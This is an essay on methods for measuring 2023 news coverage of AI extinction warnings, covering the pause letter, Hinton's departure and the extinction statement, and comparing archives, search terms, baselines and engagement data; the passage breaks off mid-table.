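# Measuring the 2023 surge in news about existential risk from AI

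## The three warnings of spring 2023 and the ways to measure their coverage

In the spring of 2023, three warnings about artificial intelligence drew heavy press coverage within about nine weeks. At the end of March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it.

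Measuring how much news these warnings produced takes some care, because the press was already writing more about AI that spring for reasons that had little to do with extinction, and the first two warnings mixed extinction with more ordinary worries. A researcher needs exact dates for the warnings and a clear rule for which articles count.

### The pause letter and its two dates

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training any system stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing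 power, and liability for harm.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, explains that the request covered only the few companies able to train such models, not all AI research, and did not affect products already on the market. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories, including Elon Musk, whose name led many of the headlines, first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

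The number of signatures depends on the date. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported over 1,100 on the night of 28 March. Three days later, Reuters reported more than 1,800 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. By the first anniversary, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The institute admitted in its FAQs that, before it was ready to publish widely, people had maliciously added others' names to the list, so an early news report may name someone who never signed.

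The date on the letter is a bigger problem for measuring coverage. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and later writers have repeated that date. Pedersen (2024) uses it in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, a study of how two publications wrote about ChatGPT. Aguirre, writing for the institute, also counted the anniversary from it. But the press reports begin a week later. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the letter in Fortune at 6:34 a.m. US Eastern time on 29 March. In an article that TIME ran the same day, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the letter as "published today". In *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio's institute, Mila, gave 29 March as the day he signed, although Daily Nous had him on the list the night before.

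A broken embargo explains at least part of the gap. The institute released the letter earlier than planned because someone had shared the embargoed text on social media. Readers could therefore react online by 28 March at the latest, and newspapers were covering the letter on the 29th.

A researcher who relies on the printed date will measure the letter's effect from seven days too early. If the letter raised coverage by the same amount every day from 29 March onwards, a two-week window opening on 22 March would include seven days without the letter and seven with it, so the average would show half of the true rise. The wrong date would therefore seriously distort a before-and-after comparison. It does not affect Pedersen's own results, because she gathered articles mentioning ChatGPT up to 20 May and did not compare the days before the letter with the days after.

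### Hinton's departure

Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with two other researchers for work on neural networks, the method behind modern chatbots. He had not signed the pause letter. The New York Times first reported his departure from Google, as Smithsonian Magazine noted in *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and Hinton confirmed it the same day, Monday 1 May. On Twitter he denied having left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that the company had "acted very responsibly", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

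Hinton's resignation also happened before it made the news. The Daily Times of Pakistan reported that he had resigned the week before, which puts the resignation in late April. Coverage could not begin until 1 May, so that is the date to use.

Hinton's departure also left no document with a title or fixed wording, so a researcher has to find the coverage by searching for his name together with "Google" or words such as "quit" and "resigned". Some results will be career profiles, or articles about competition between Google and Microsoft, that barely mention the danger to humanity. Hinton himself spoke to The New York Times about several dangers, including malicious users and machines that become more intelligent than humans.

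### The extinction statement

The third warning is the easiest to identify. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, gives it in 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The last ten words, beginning with "alongside", compare the risk from AI with other risks.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The pause letter had drawn few names from the leading labs, so the presence of the three chief executives was news. The center confirmed each signature by email or in person, which avoided the trouble over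 false names.

The signatories asked for no particular policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short because a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message and split experts who shared the general concern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up the discussion.

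Journalists and scholars have since conflated the two texts. Roose and Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, both called the May statement an open letter, the same label given to the March letter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), an academic work on evaluating generative AI, groups the two as "the Pause letters", although the statement did not call for a pause. A search for "open letter" and "AI" will return articles about both. Reports on the May statement often mention the March letter too, as Roose's does, so even a search for the March letter's title can return articles about the May statement.

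### What else was in the news

The warnings came during a busy stretch of AI news that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed eight days before the date printed on the pause letter.

| When the news broke | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A product |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A product |
| 28–29 March | The pause letter reaches the public (printed date 22 March) | Misinformation, jobs, loss of control |
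| 29 March | TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article | Dangers of smarter-than-human AI |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports Hinton's departure | Several dangers, including AI smarter than people |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee | Regulation |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement | Extinction |
| Early June | A British government adviser gives a warning on television | AI able to kill many people |

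Of the three warnings, Yudkowsky's article is the hardest to separate from another, because it appeared in TIME on 29 March, the same day newspapers reported the pause letter. He argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Daily totals can't be divided between the article and the letter, so the only way to separate that day's coverage is to read the news stories.

Altman's testimony came exactly two weeks before the extinction statement. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators, and he asked for government regulation. Some reporters will have covered this as a warning about humanity's future and others as a story about licensing rules. Matt Clifford, who was helping the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI policy, suggested in an interview in the first week of June that systems capable of killing many people might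 be only two years away. The interview came within days of the extinction statement, so a count of early June coverage includes both.

Much of the other AI news was not about extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that fake images of Donald Trump under arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket were spreading online in the week of the pause letter. That same week, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Coverage of these stories raises the total number of AI articles around 29 March.

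### What counts as existential-risk news

Philosophers usually call a danger existential if it could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. For news about AI, the relevant outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future or regain that power. Existential-risk news means news items that discuss AI causing either outcome.

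The pause letter shows why existential-risk news needs to be separated from other AI news. Its signatories asked four questions, about propaganda, automating jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation. Only the last two concern existential risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the drafters had combined two different worries. He was confident they had done so on purpose, since a pause would help with both. A newspaper article about the letter that discusses only jobs is AI news but not existential-risk news.

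Pedersen used a broader category, "Vulnerability, Fear, and Existential Risk", which includes both the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that new AI tools threaten the survival of civilisation and Altman's proposal for a global licensing system. Harari's claim also fits the narrower definition, but the licensing proposal alone does not. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who studied how present-day AI influences decisions about matters such as nuclear war, told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse. Her argument is harder to classify because AI contributes to the catastrophe without being its sole cause, so researchers have to decide beforehand whether to include it.

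Search words are a poor substitute for a definition of relevant coverage because they can miss relevant articles and return irrelevant ones. The body of the pause letter contains neither "extinction" nor "existential"; the second word appears only in the titles of two works in the notes. Kahn's report for Fortune contains neither word, although he wrote that the letter raised the prospect of a superintelligence gravely endangering human civilisation. He also spelled the technology "A.I.", with full stops, as The New York Times did. An archive search for "AI" and "extinction" may therefore miss his article. Adding "existential" to the search will bring in stories about an existential threat to a search engine's profits.

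### Four measures and a baseline

The simplest measure of how much the press published is the article count, the number of items in a news archive that match a search in a given period. The count depends heavily on how researchers choose sources, search terms and filters. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) describe their choices in detail in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They chose 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, leaving out those that require a subscription, and ran Google searches for three keywords on each. The searches returned 15,539 articles. They then removed about 61 percent of these, made up of 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 4,525 articles that did not mention AI in the text itself, and 132 in other languages. Their collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so researchers cannot use it to study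 how coverage of the statement faded.

Share is the number of existential-risk items divided by the number of all AI items in the same outlets over the same period. Researchers can use it to check whether existential risk took up more of the news about AI or only grew along with it. If a hypothetical outlet went from 5 existential-risk items among 100 on AI to 20 among 400, the number of existential-risk items would quadruple but their share would stay at 5 percent.

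Engagement, the sum of likes, shares and comments that articles receive on social media, measures how strongly readers reacted. It can change independently of the number of articles published. One article that readers share 50,000 times adds 50,000 to engagement and one to the article count.

Counting sources, the people and organisations that journalists quote or cite, shows whose views reached the public. Kahn's report shows two difficulties. Musk appears in the headline and the text, but Kahn does not quote him, so he would be near the top in a count of names and missing from a count of quotations. Kahn also updated the article on the day it appeared, adding comments from Anthropic and from three academics critical of the letter, so a researcher using the first version would find a noticeably different set of sources.

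A researcher can identify a surge only by comparing these figures with a baseline, the level of coverage before the event. For the pause letter, the weeks just before 29 March include the release of GPT-4. For the extinction statement, the weeks before 30 May include Hinton's departure and Altman's testimony, so a baseline from May already contains part of the surge. A baseline from autumn 2022, before ChatGPT, avoids that problem, but the measured rise then includes all the coverage prompted by chatbots.

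## Counting the articles and choosing a baseline

Counting the articles in the 2023 surge requires choosing an archive, search words, a rule for reprints and a comparison period. Each choice can change the result severalfold, and there is no standard figure to check a new count against. No one appears to have published a monthly or daily count of existential-risk articles from the archives researchers usually use, and the published figures all measure related things instead. These archives include Factiva and ProQuest, which are commercial newspaper databases; Media Cloud, an archive of online news; the GDELT Project, which tracks news around the world, including television; and the NOW corpus, which contains billions of words from online newspapers and magazines.

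### The archive and its outlets

The closest thing to a direct count is *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a post on a University of Nottingham blog. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis, another commercial news database, for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned over 2,000 English-language items published since 2005. About 200 of these were from UK newspapers, the oldest from 2007. She saw a clear rise on the Nexis timeline from about 2017, long before ChatGPT, and thought that progress in machine learning and growing ethical concerns probably explained it.

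Nerlich's total can't show how much coverage rose in spring 2023, because she did not break it down by month or year. Her 2,000 items since the start of 2005 average about nine a month, but that average combines many quiet years with the ten weeks after the pause letter. The total would be the same whether 200 or 1,000 of the items appeared in those ten weeks. She headed her passage on 2023 "existential risk discourse explodes", and she may well be right, but she gave no figure for the increase. Databases also add and drop newspapers over the years, so part of a long rise can come from having more newspapers to search. To get a multiplier, a researcher would have to run her search twice over the same list of newspapers, once for a baseline period and once for the spring.

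The list of newspapers matters as much as the database. For *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) of the University of Málaga collected headlines on any AI topic from ten newspapers in five countries. They found 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 in the six months after it, a 5.16-fold increase. The increase varied widely by newspaper. Headlines in La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional newspaper, did not quite double, while they increased 4.93-fold in The Guardian, 10.69-fold in The New York Times, 27-fold in the Manchester Evening News and 37.6-fold in the Münchner Merkur, a regional paper in Munich.

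The newspapers with the largest multipliers had previously written very little about AI. La Voz de Galicia ran 79 AI headlines in the first six months, more than The Guardian's 54, which left less room for a large multiplier. A researcher could report a doubling or a 37-fold rise from the same collection, depending on the newspaper. Existential-risk news is only a small part of AI news, so its multipliers for single newspapers would vary even more. A group of outlets gives a steadier figure, provided the researcher chooses the group before looking at the results.

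### The search words

"Existential risk" is a scholarly term, and the extinction statement uses the plainer word "extinction" and never "existential". DW put "risk of extinction" in its headline. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC, used the same phrase in its title and described AI as a "potential existential threat to humanity". A search for "existential risk" in headlines and opening paragraphs would miss both reports.

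The pause letter is harder to find with a keyword search because its body contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". The Future of Life Institute wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and "loss of control of our civilization" instead. The letter's notes cite works with "existential risk" in their titles, so a search for that phrase would find only reprints that include the notes.

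| Text | "Existential risk" | "Extinction" | Other wording for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | No | Yes | "societal-scale risks" |
| Pause letter without its notes (Future of Life Institute) | No | No | "loss of control of our civilization" |
| Kahn's report on the pause letter | No | No | A superintelligence endangering civilisation |
| Report on the statement, headline and opening (DW) | No | Yes | "most severe risks" |
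| Report on the statement, headline and opening (Vincent) | No | Yes | "existential threat" |

A longer list of search words would catch more of these texts, but also more irrelevant ones. "Extinction" near "AI" can match stories about conservationists using AI to protect rare species. "Existential risk" can produce false matches too. The University of Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, so an article that quotes one of its members on pandemics and mentions AI elsewhere would match Nerlich's search. Nerlich found that the centre and one of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, dominated the British discussion for some time. Some of the older items in her total may be there only because of the centre's name.

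The article count measures attention to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, whether or not the writers believed it, so it should include articles that discuss the idea and reject it. Nerlich cites one such article, published in The Independent on 4 June 2023, in which Rees called AI a "pandemic-scale threat" but did not expect it to end humanity.

The order in which a database applies AND and OR can also affect which articles a search returns. Nerlich gave her search as "existential risk" AND AI OR "artificial intelligence", with no brackets. If the database applies OR first, it returns articles that contain "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence", as she intended. If it applies AND first, it returns articles that contain both "existential risk" and "AI", plus every article that contains "artificial intelligence", even if it doesn't mention existential risk.

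LexisNexis' *Connector Order and Priority* (2020), a help page for the Nexis Uni edition of the database, puts OR before AND, so the missing brackets probably didn't distort Nerlich's count. The count is also too small to include every article about AI. It found 2,000 items in all English-language news since 2005, while the ten newspapers in the Málaga study ran 1,409 AI headlines in half a year. ProQuest's *Search Tips* puts AND before OR, so anyone who copied Nerlich's search into ProQuest would count a large part of all AI news as existential-risk news. Brackets prevent this in both databases because they override the normal order, as LexisNexis' *Parentheses to group terms in searches* explains.

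A safer Nexis search would be something like this: (AI or "artificial intelligence") w/75 (extinct! or "existential risk" or "existential threat"). The "w/75" requires the two sets of terms to appear within 75 words of each other, which LexisNexis treats as roughly a paragraph. The exclamation mark stands for any ending, so "extinct!" finds both "extinct" and "extinction". This search would find the reports by DW and Vincent but still miss Kahn's. To find all the coverage of the pause letter, a researcher also needs to search for the letter itself, then read the results to see which discuss extinction or loss of control.

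Another approach is to track one dramatic word over decades. Erik Bleich and Christopher Star, professors at Middlebury College, did this with "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic" and described the results in The Conversation. They collected every article containing either word in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from 1980 through 2023. After they removed articles centred on religion and entertainment, 9,380 remained that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear war.

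This is good evidence that 2023 was an unusual year, because the newspapers and the search words stayed the same for 44 years. It doesn't give the size of the spring surge, because Bleich and Star reported which subject came out ahead over the whole year and did not separate the months around the three warnings. The word "apocalypse" appears in neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, and journalists also use it for lesser troubles. Felix Simon, who studies news at the University of Oxford, told the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of new technology often includes claims of a "nearing apocalypse for industry XYZ". The subjects also overlap, since the extinction statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war. An article that quoted it and used the word "apocalyptic" could count towards three of the four subjects.

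Bleich and Star counted articles and suggested that newspapers could be used to gauge public concern. The Independent's *Dinner party conversation turns morbid* presented their results as evidence that people were talking about the apocalypse more often, although they had not counted conversations.

### Reprints and passing mentions

News agencies such as Reuters sell the same story to many newspapers, and a database may store each printed copy as a separate item. Including the copies gives a better measure of how widely the news spread, because people reading a local newspaper see the story whether or not a local reporter wrote it. To measure how much new reporting journalists did, it is better to leave the copies out.

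Copies change the multiplier only if they make up a different share of the items in each period, which is likely here. Newspapers often reprint agency reports of events such as a statement signed by the heads of leading AI companies, while the occasional essay on the end of humanity usually appears once. In an invented example, a search finds an average of 10 items a month in 2022 and 300 in the peak month of 2023, a multiplier of 30. If 180 of the 300 items and 2 of the 10 are copies, removing them leaves 120 and 8, which lowers the multiplier to 15.

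Reading the search results can remove even more articles than deleting duplicates. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. After removing duplicates and misidentified pieces, they read the remaining 318 and judged that only 74 were really about AI. One rejected article was about military and civilian research and mentioned AI only as an example of a useful field.

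Three readers from economics, computer science and political science sorted the remaining 74 articles by the kind of risk at the centre of the argument. Only 11 were mainly about long-term risk, which the team defined as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats to humanity. A single mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11, so the total depended heavily on how often one person sent articles to newspapers. The readers divided the articles among themselves, so the study has no measure of how often two readers would have agreed. In 2024, Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried using Gemma, a language model, to sort the articles, but its risk labels were unreliable. Newer models may do much better.

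The Swedish search was for AI in general, so a search that also requires "extinction" should return fewer irrelevant articles. Some would remain, and they could raise or lower the multiplier. Before the warnings, AI often appeared in lists of possible catastrophes, alongside asteroids and pandemics. If a researcher reads the articles and excludes a larger share of those older ones than of those from spring 2023, the baseline shrinks and the multiplier grows. A researcher who can't read everything can read a random sample from each period and use it to correct both totals. Nexis also has an "atleast" command, which returns only articles that use a word at least a chosen number of times, but it would exclude short news reports as well as passing mentions.

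### The comparison period

The choice of baseline can change the result more than anything else. In the invented archive, the peak of 300 items was 30 times the 2022 average. If the same search found 60 items in February 2023, when chatbots were already big news, the peak would be only 5 times that month's count. Both multipliers are correct, so a headline could use either.

A third baseline allows for growth that was already under way. If the invented archive had 20 items in December, 40 in January and 60 in February, coverage was growing by 20 items a month before any of the warnings. At that rate, May would have had 120 items, so a May peak of 300 is only 2.5 times the baseline.

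| Baseline (all figures invented) | Items a month | Peak of 300 as a multiple | Excess coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2022 | 10 | 30 | 290 |
| February 2023 | 60 | 5 | 240 |
| December–February trend continued to May | 120 | 2.5 | 180 |

The multiples in the table differ by a factor of twelve. Excess coverage, the number of items beyond what the baseline predicts, varies much less because it is calculated by subtraction instead of division. When the baseline is tiny, a few articles can change the multiple a great deal. If the 2022 average were 8 instead of 10, the multiple at the peak would rise from 30 to 37.5, but excess coverage would grow by only two items. For a subject as rare as AI extinction was in 2022, excess coverage is the safer figure to lead with, and the multiple should always appear with the two counts used to calculate it.

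The Málaga counts show the same problem with real data. Sanguinetti and Palomo compared two half-years and got a ratio of 5.16, but their monthly totals rose about tenfold, from 44 headlines in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues found about a sixfold rise, from 132 to 842 AI articles a month. All three figures concern AI news as a whole, and they could differ simply because they cover different periods and outlets.

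AI was already in the news in the months before ChatGPT. Sanguinetti and Palomo noted that image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had attracted strong coverage in the second half of 2022. January and February 2023 make a still higher baseline. The Columbia Journalism Review found, using Media Cloud, that online coverage of ChatGPT picked up considerably in those two months, as Microsoft and Google announced rival products.

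The best baseline depends on the question. To measure how much press coverage had changed since before chatbots, researchers should use the months before ChatGPT. To estimate what the three warnings added, early 2023 is a fairer baseline, preferably including a trend and ending before GPT-4's release on 14 March. Calendar months fit the events badly. The March total, for example, includes only three days of newspaper coverage of the pause letter.

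### The closest published counts

The closest thing to a monthly count comes from Spain. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) used Factiva to collect 2,705 articles containing "IA" (Spanish for "AI") from six news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. They picked out passages containing "riesgo" ("risk") and sorted them by what was in danger. The largest group was 152 statements about risks to civilisation and humanity, including 25 in April, 31 in May and 42 in November, when governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety.

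Those three months account for 98 of the 152 statements, and the other nine average six each. April therefore had about four times as many statements as an ordinary month that year, and May about five times as many. This is probably the best available clue to the size of the spring rise, though a rough one. The nine ordinary months include the summer and early autumn, after the warnings, so they are not a true baseline, and the collection has no months from before ChatGPT. The figures also count statements, and one article can contain several.

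The category is also wider than existential risk, because García-Orosa and colleagues included autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage that could destabilise societies. But an article that warned of "extinción" without using the word "riesgo" would not appear. Their table also contains an error. For the newspaper El Confidencial, it gives 111 passages containing the word for risk but 282 containing that word in connection with AI, and the second number can't be larger than the first. The error is a reason to check the monthly figures against the original articles before relying on them, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

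Other researchers have measured the tone of the coverage. Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" from nine features of each headline, including whether AI performed the action, whether the verb normally describes a human, and how many people or places the headline named. One feature recorded whether the headline presented AI as a threat, for instance by escaping human control, replacing people or helping someone kill. They then combined all nine statistically into a score from 0 to 10.

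After ChatGPT's launch the average score rose by 10.59 percent. It rose by 61.41 percent in the five regional newspapers and fell by 6.82 percent in the five national ones, and in both groups it began to decline in March, the month of the pause letter. The index measures how newspapers wrote headlines on AI, so the fall doesn't show that national newspapers paid less attention to extinction. They could have published many more articles on it while their score fell. The index also treats concrete names as a sign of less anxiety, so a headline about Hinton leaving Google would score lower for naming both. Its nine features were only weakly consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.7.

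Other published work with these archives is less relevant. Nanji's *The Incredible Growth of AI-Related Terms in Media Reports* summarised a study of ten years of the NOW corpus by the company Everypixel. Use of "AI" grew steadily from 2016 and surged from late 2022, and "AI safety" and "responsible AI" also became much more common after 2022. Nanji gave no numbers and no result for "extinction" or "existential risk". "AI safety" can't be used as a substitute for those terms because it also covers biased or unreliable products. The corpus measures how often words occur, so one article that uses a term twenty times adds as much as twenty articles that each use it once.

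The Columbia Journalism Review used GDELT data to track television coverage of ChatGPT, and The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) tracked mentions of OpenAI. The same data could presumably show how often presenters said "extinction" on 30 May 2023. Horvathova's thesis at the London School of Economics studied AI as an existential risk in the British news, but it closely analysed the language of selected articles, a method that can't show how many such articles were published.

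## Dating the peak and assigning it to an event

The date of the peak depends on what a researcher counts. Among events up to the end of May, social media users reacted most strongly to the news that Hinton had left Google. Television mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT surged in January and February, before any of the three warnings. Few people searched the web for "AI extinction" at any point that spring. Without a daily count of existential-risk articles, researchers can't tell which warning produced the most news and have to date the peak from these less direct measures.

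### Engagement with articles

The most specific published claim about a peak comes from NewsWhip, which sells data on how people react to news on social media. Corzo (2023), in *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*, reported more than 17 million engagements with AI articles in the first five months of the year, against 15.8 million in all of 2022. That is about 3.4 million a month, roughly 2.6 times the 2022 average of 1.3 million.

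The New York Times' report on Hinton drew over 88,000 engagements and caused the year's biggest spike up to then. AI articles together averaged about 113,000 engagements a day, so this article drew more than three quarters of a normal day's total, but only about half a percent of the five-month total. A Reuters story about Musk's planned rival to ChatGPT drew 61,000, and a Business Insider story in which the rapper Ice Cube called AI music "demonic" drew nearly 30,000. Hinton's departure was the biggest AI story by this measure, but other AI stories unrelated to extinction came fairly close.

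Corzo published on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement. The Hinton article had been collecting likes and shares for a month by then, which gave it an advantage in the ranking. The ranking also favours news that one outlet breaks. The New York Times had the Hinton story first, which gave readers an obvious article to share, while many outlets reported the statement on the same day. If ten of them had each drawn 15,000 engagements, the statement would have drawn far more engagement in total than Hinton's departure without any single article reaching 88,000. A fairer comparison would add up the engagement with every article on each event over its first seven days.

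NewsWhip also sells a monitoring service, and the report ends by offering readers a demonstration of it. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Corzo did not list the search terms used for the count, so other researchers can't repeat it or work out how much of the 17 million concerned existential risk.

Readership may give yet another date. In Techdirt's *2023*, a critical review of that year's AI coverage, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, calls a February New York Times story about the company's Bing chatbot one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Scott gave no number, but a researcher with the newspaper's readership data might well find that readership of its AI coverage peaked about six weeks before the pause letter.

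### Articles and television

Journalists were already writing much more about AI before the first warning. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, 3.6 times as many.

Television coverage of ChatGPT picked up that winter along with online coverage. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* that stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. The business channel CNBC covered ChatGPT the most, and among the general news channels, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC did. About six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting roughly as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

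These figures count mentions of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to existential-risk news. CNN and Fox News covered how chatbots would affect education and jobs, and Fox News also raised concerns about political bias. The extinction statement does not mention ChatGPT, and reports on it might not either, so the count could miss much of the statement's coverage.

The search term matters just as much on television. The GDELT Project has published several timelines from the same archive of broadcasts, and they peak at different times. *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News* shows weekly mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT surging in January and February, falling, and rising again in May. *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest* shows mentions of "generative AI" and "large language models" surging on business channels in April and leveling off in July, while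 general news channels hardly use the terms. *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* covers mentions of OpenAI or Altman over a longer period, and the largest burst came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. None of these searches included "extinction".

Hinton's departure, Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement all fell in May, so the rise that month has at least three possible causes. A search for "OpenAI" would over-represent coverage of the testimony because Altman ran the company. Weekly counts can separate the three events, which fell in the weeks beginning 1, 15 and 29 May, but monthly counts, such as the Spanish one by García-Orosa and colleagues, combine them.

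The counts by Ryazanov and colleagues and by the Málaga team stop at about the end of May, too early to date a peak. When a series ends at its highest point, coverage may have kept rising after the count stopped. Coverage certainly continued in this case. Techdirt notes that TIME's cover story of 12 June had the headline "The End of Humanity".

### Web searches

Web searches measure what people want to know more about. Most researchers who study them use Google Trends, a free tool that shows search volume as a percentage of the highest point on each graph, not as a number of searches. To give the percentages some meaning, *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared AI searches with more familiar ones. Between ChatGPT's release and February 2023, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift. By then, global searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what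 people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years but were still only about as common as searches about colonising the moon.

The warnings don't seem to have changed this much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the November summit in Britain. They argued from this that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but warned that search data are volatile and a limited measure of public concern. Counting searches for one phrase also misses people who were alarmed by the Hinton story but might have typed his name or "is AI dangerous" instead.

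Grunewald (2023) read the search data differently, finding in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* that interest in existential risk from AI increased rapidly that spring. The two findings are compatible, because searches for a term can multiply several times over and still be rare compared with other searches. Grunewald put each topic on its own scale, which makes a rise from a tiny starting point easy to see. He attributed the increase to the release of GPT-4 and four later events, including the three warnings, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

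Searches can follow the news closely, but not consistently enough for Google Trends to replace an article count. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* describes nearly identical curves for news coverage and searches, both starting to climb on 4 January 2023, although a small peak in coverage on 7 December had no counterpart in searches. The match did not hold for "generative AI" later in the year, when American searches declined while business channels kept mentioning it as often as before.

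A jump in searches may also be unrelated to the news. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. One reader suggested that a European Commission consultation on AI rules was the cause, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the rise began. Such a sudden start and stop may come from a change in how Google collected or processed the data. Before attributing a jump in searches to a warning, a researcher should at least check that the news came first.

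Combining many search terms doesn't remove the need for an outside check. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to advances in AI, merges monthly searches for 20 terms into one index, after rescaling each term because Google's figures for separately collected terms are not comparable. The index had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but this was based on only three points in time. Two unrelated series of that length would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60 percent of the time.

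| Measure | Late March: pause letter | Early May: Hinton | End of May: extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in Spanish news about risks to civilisation (García-Orosa and colleagues) | 25 in April | 31 in May as a whole | Only two days fall in the May figure |
| Television mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT (GDELT Project) | Down from the surge in January and February | Rise at some point in May | Rise at some point in May |
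| Web searches for "AI extinction" (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Extremely low | Extremely low | Extremely low |
| Engagement with AI articles (Corzo) | Smaller spike than in early May | Largest spike up to 1 June | About two days of data |

Only the engagement figures link a peak to one of the warnings, and they are the figures that treat the extinction statement least fairly.

### Dividing coverage between overlapping events

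Suppose an archive normally has 20 existential-risk items a day. In the seven days after a warning, it has 120, 90, 60, 45, 35, 28 and 22 items, or 400 in all. An ordinary week would have had 7 × 20 = 140, so the excess coverage is 260 items. By day seven the count is only two items above the baseline, so a longer window would add little.

Now suppose a second warning comes on day four and adds 80, 56, 32 and 20 items over the rest of the week.

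| Items (all invented) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| Added by the first warning | 100 | 70 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 260 |
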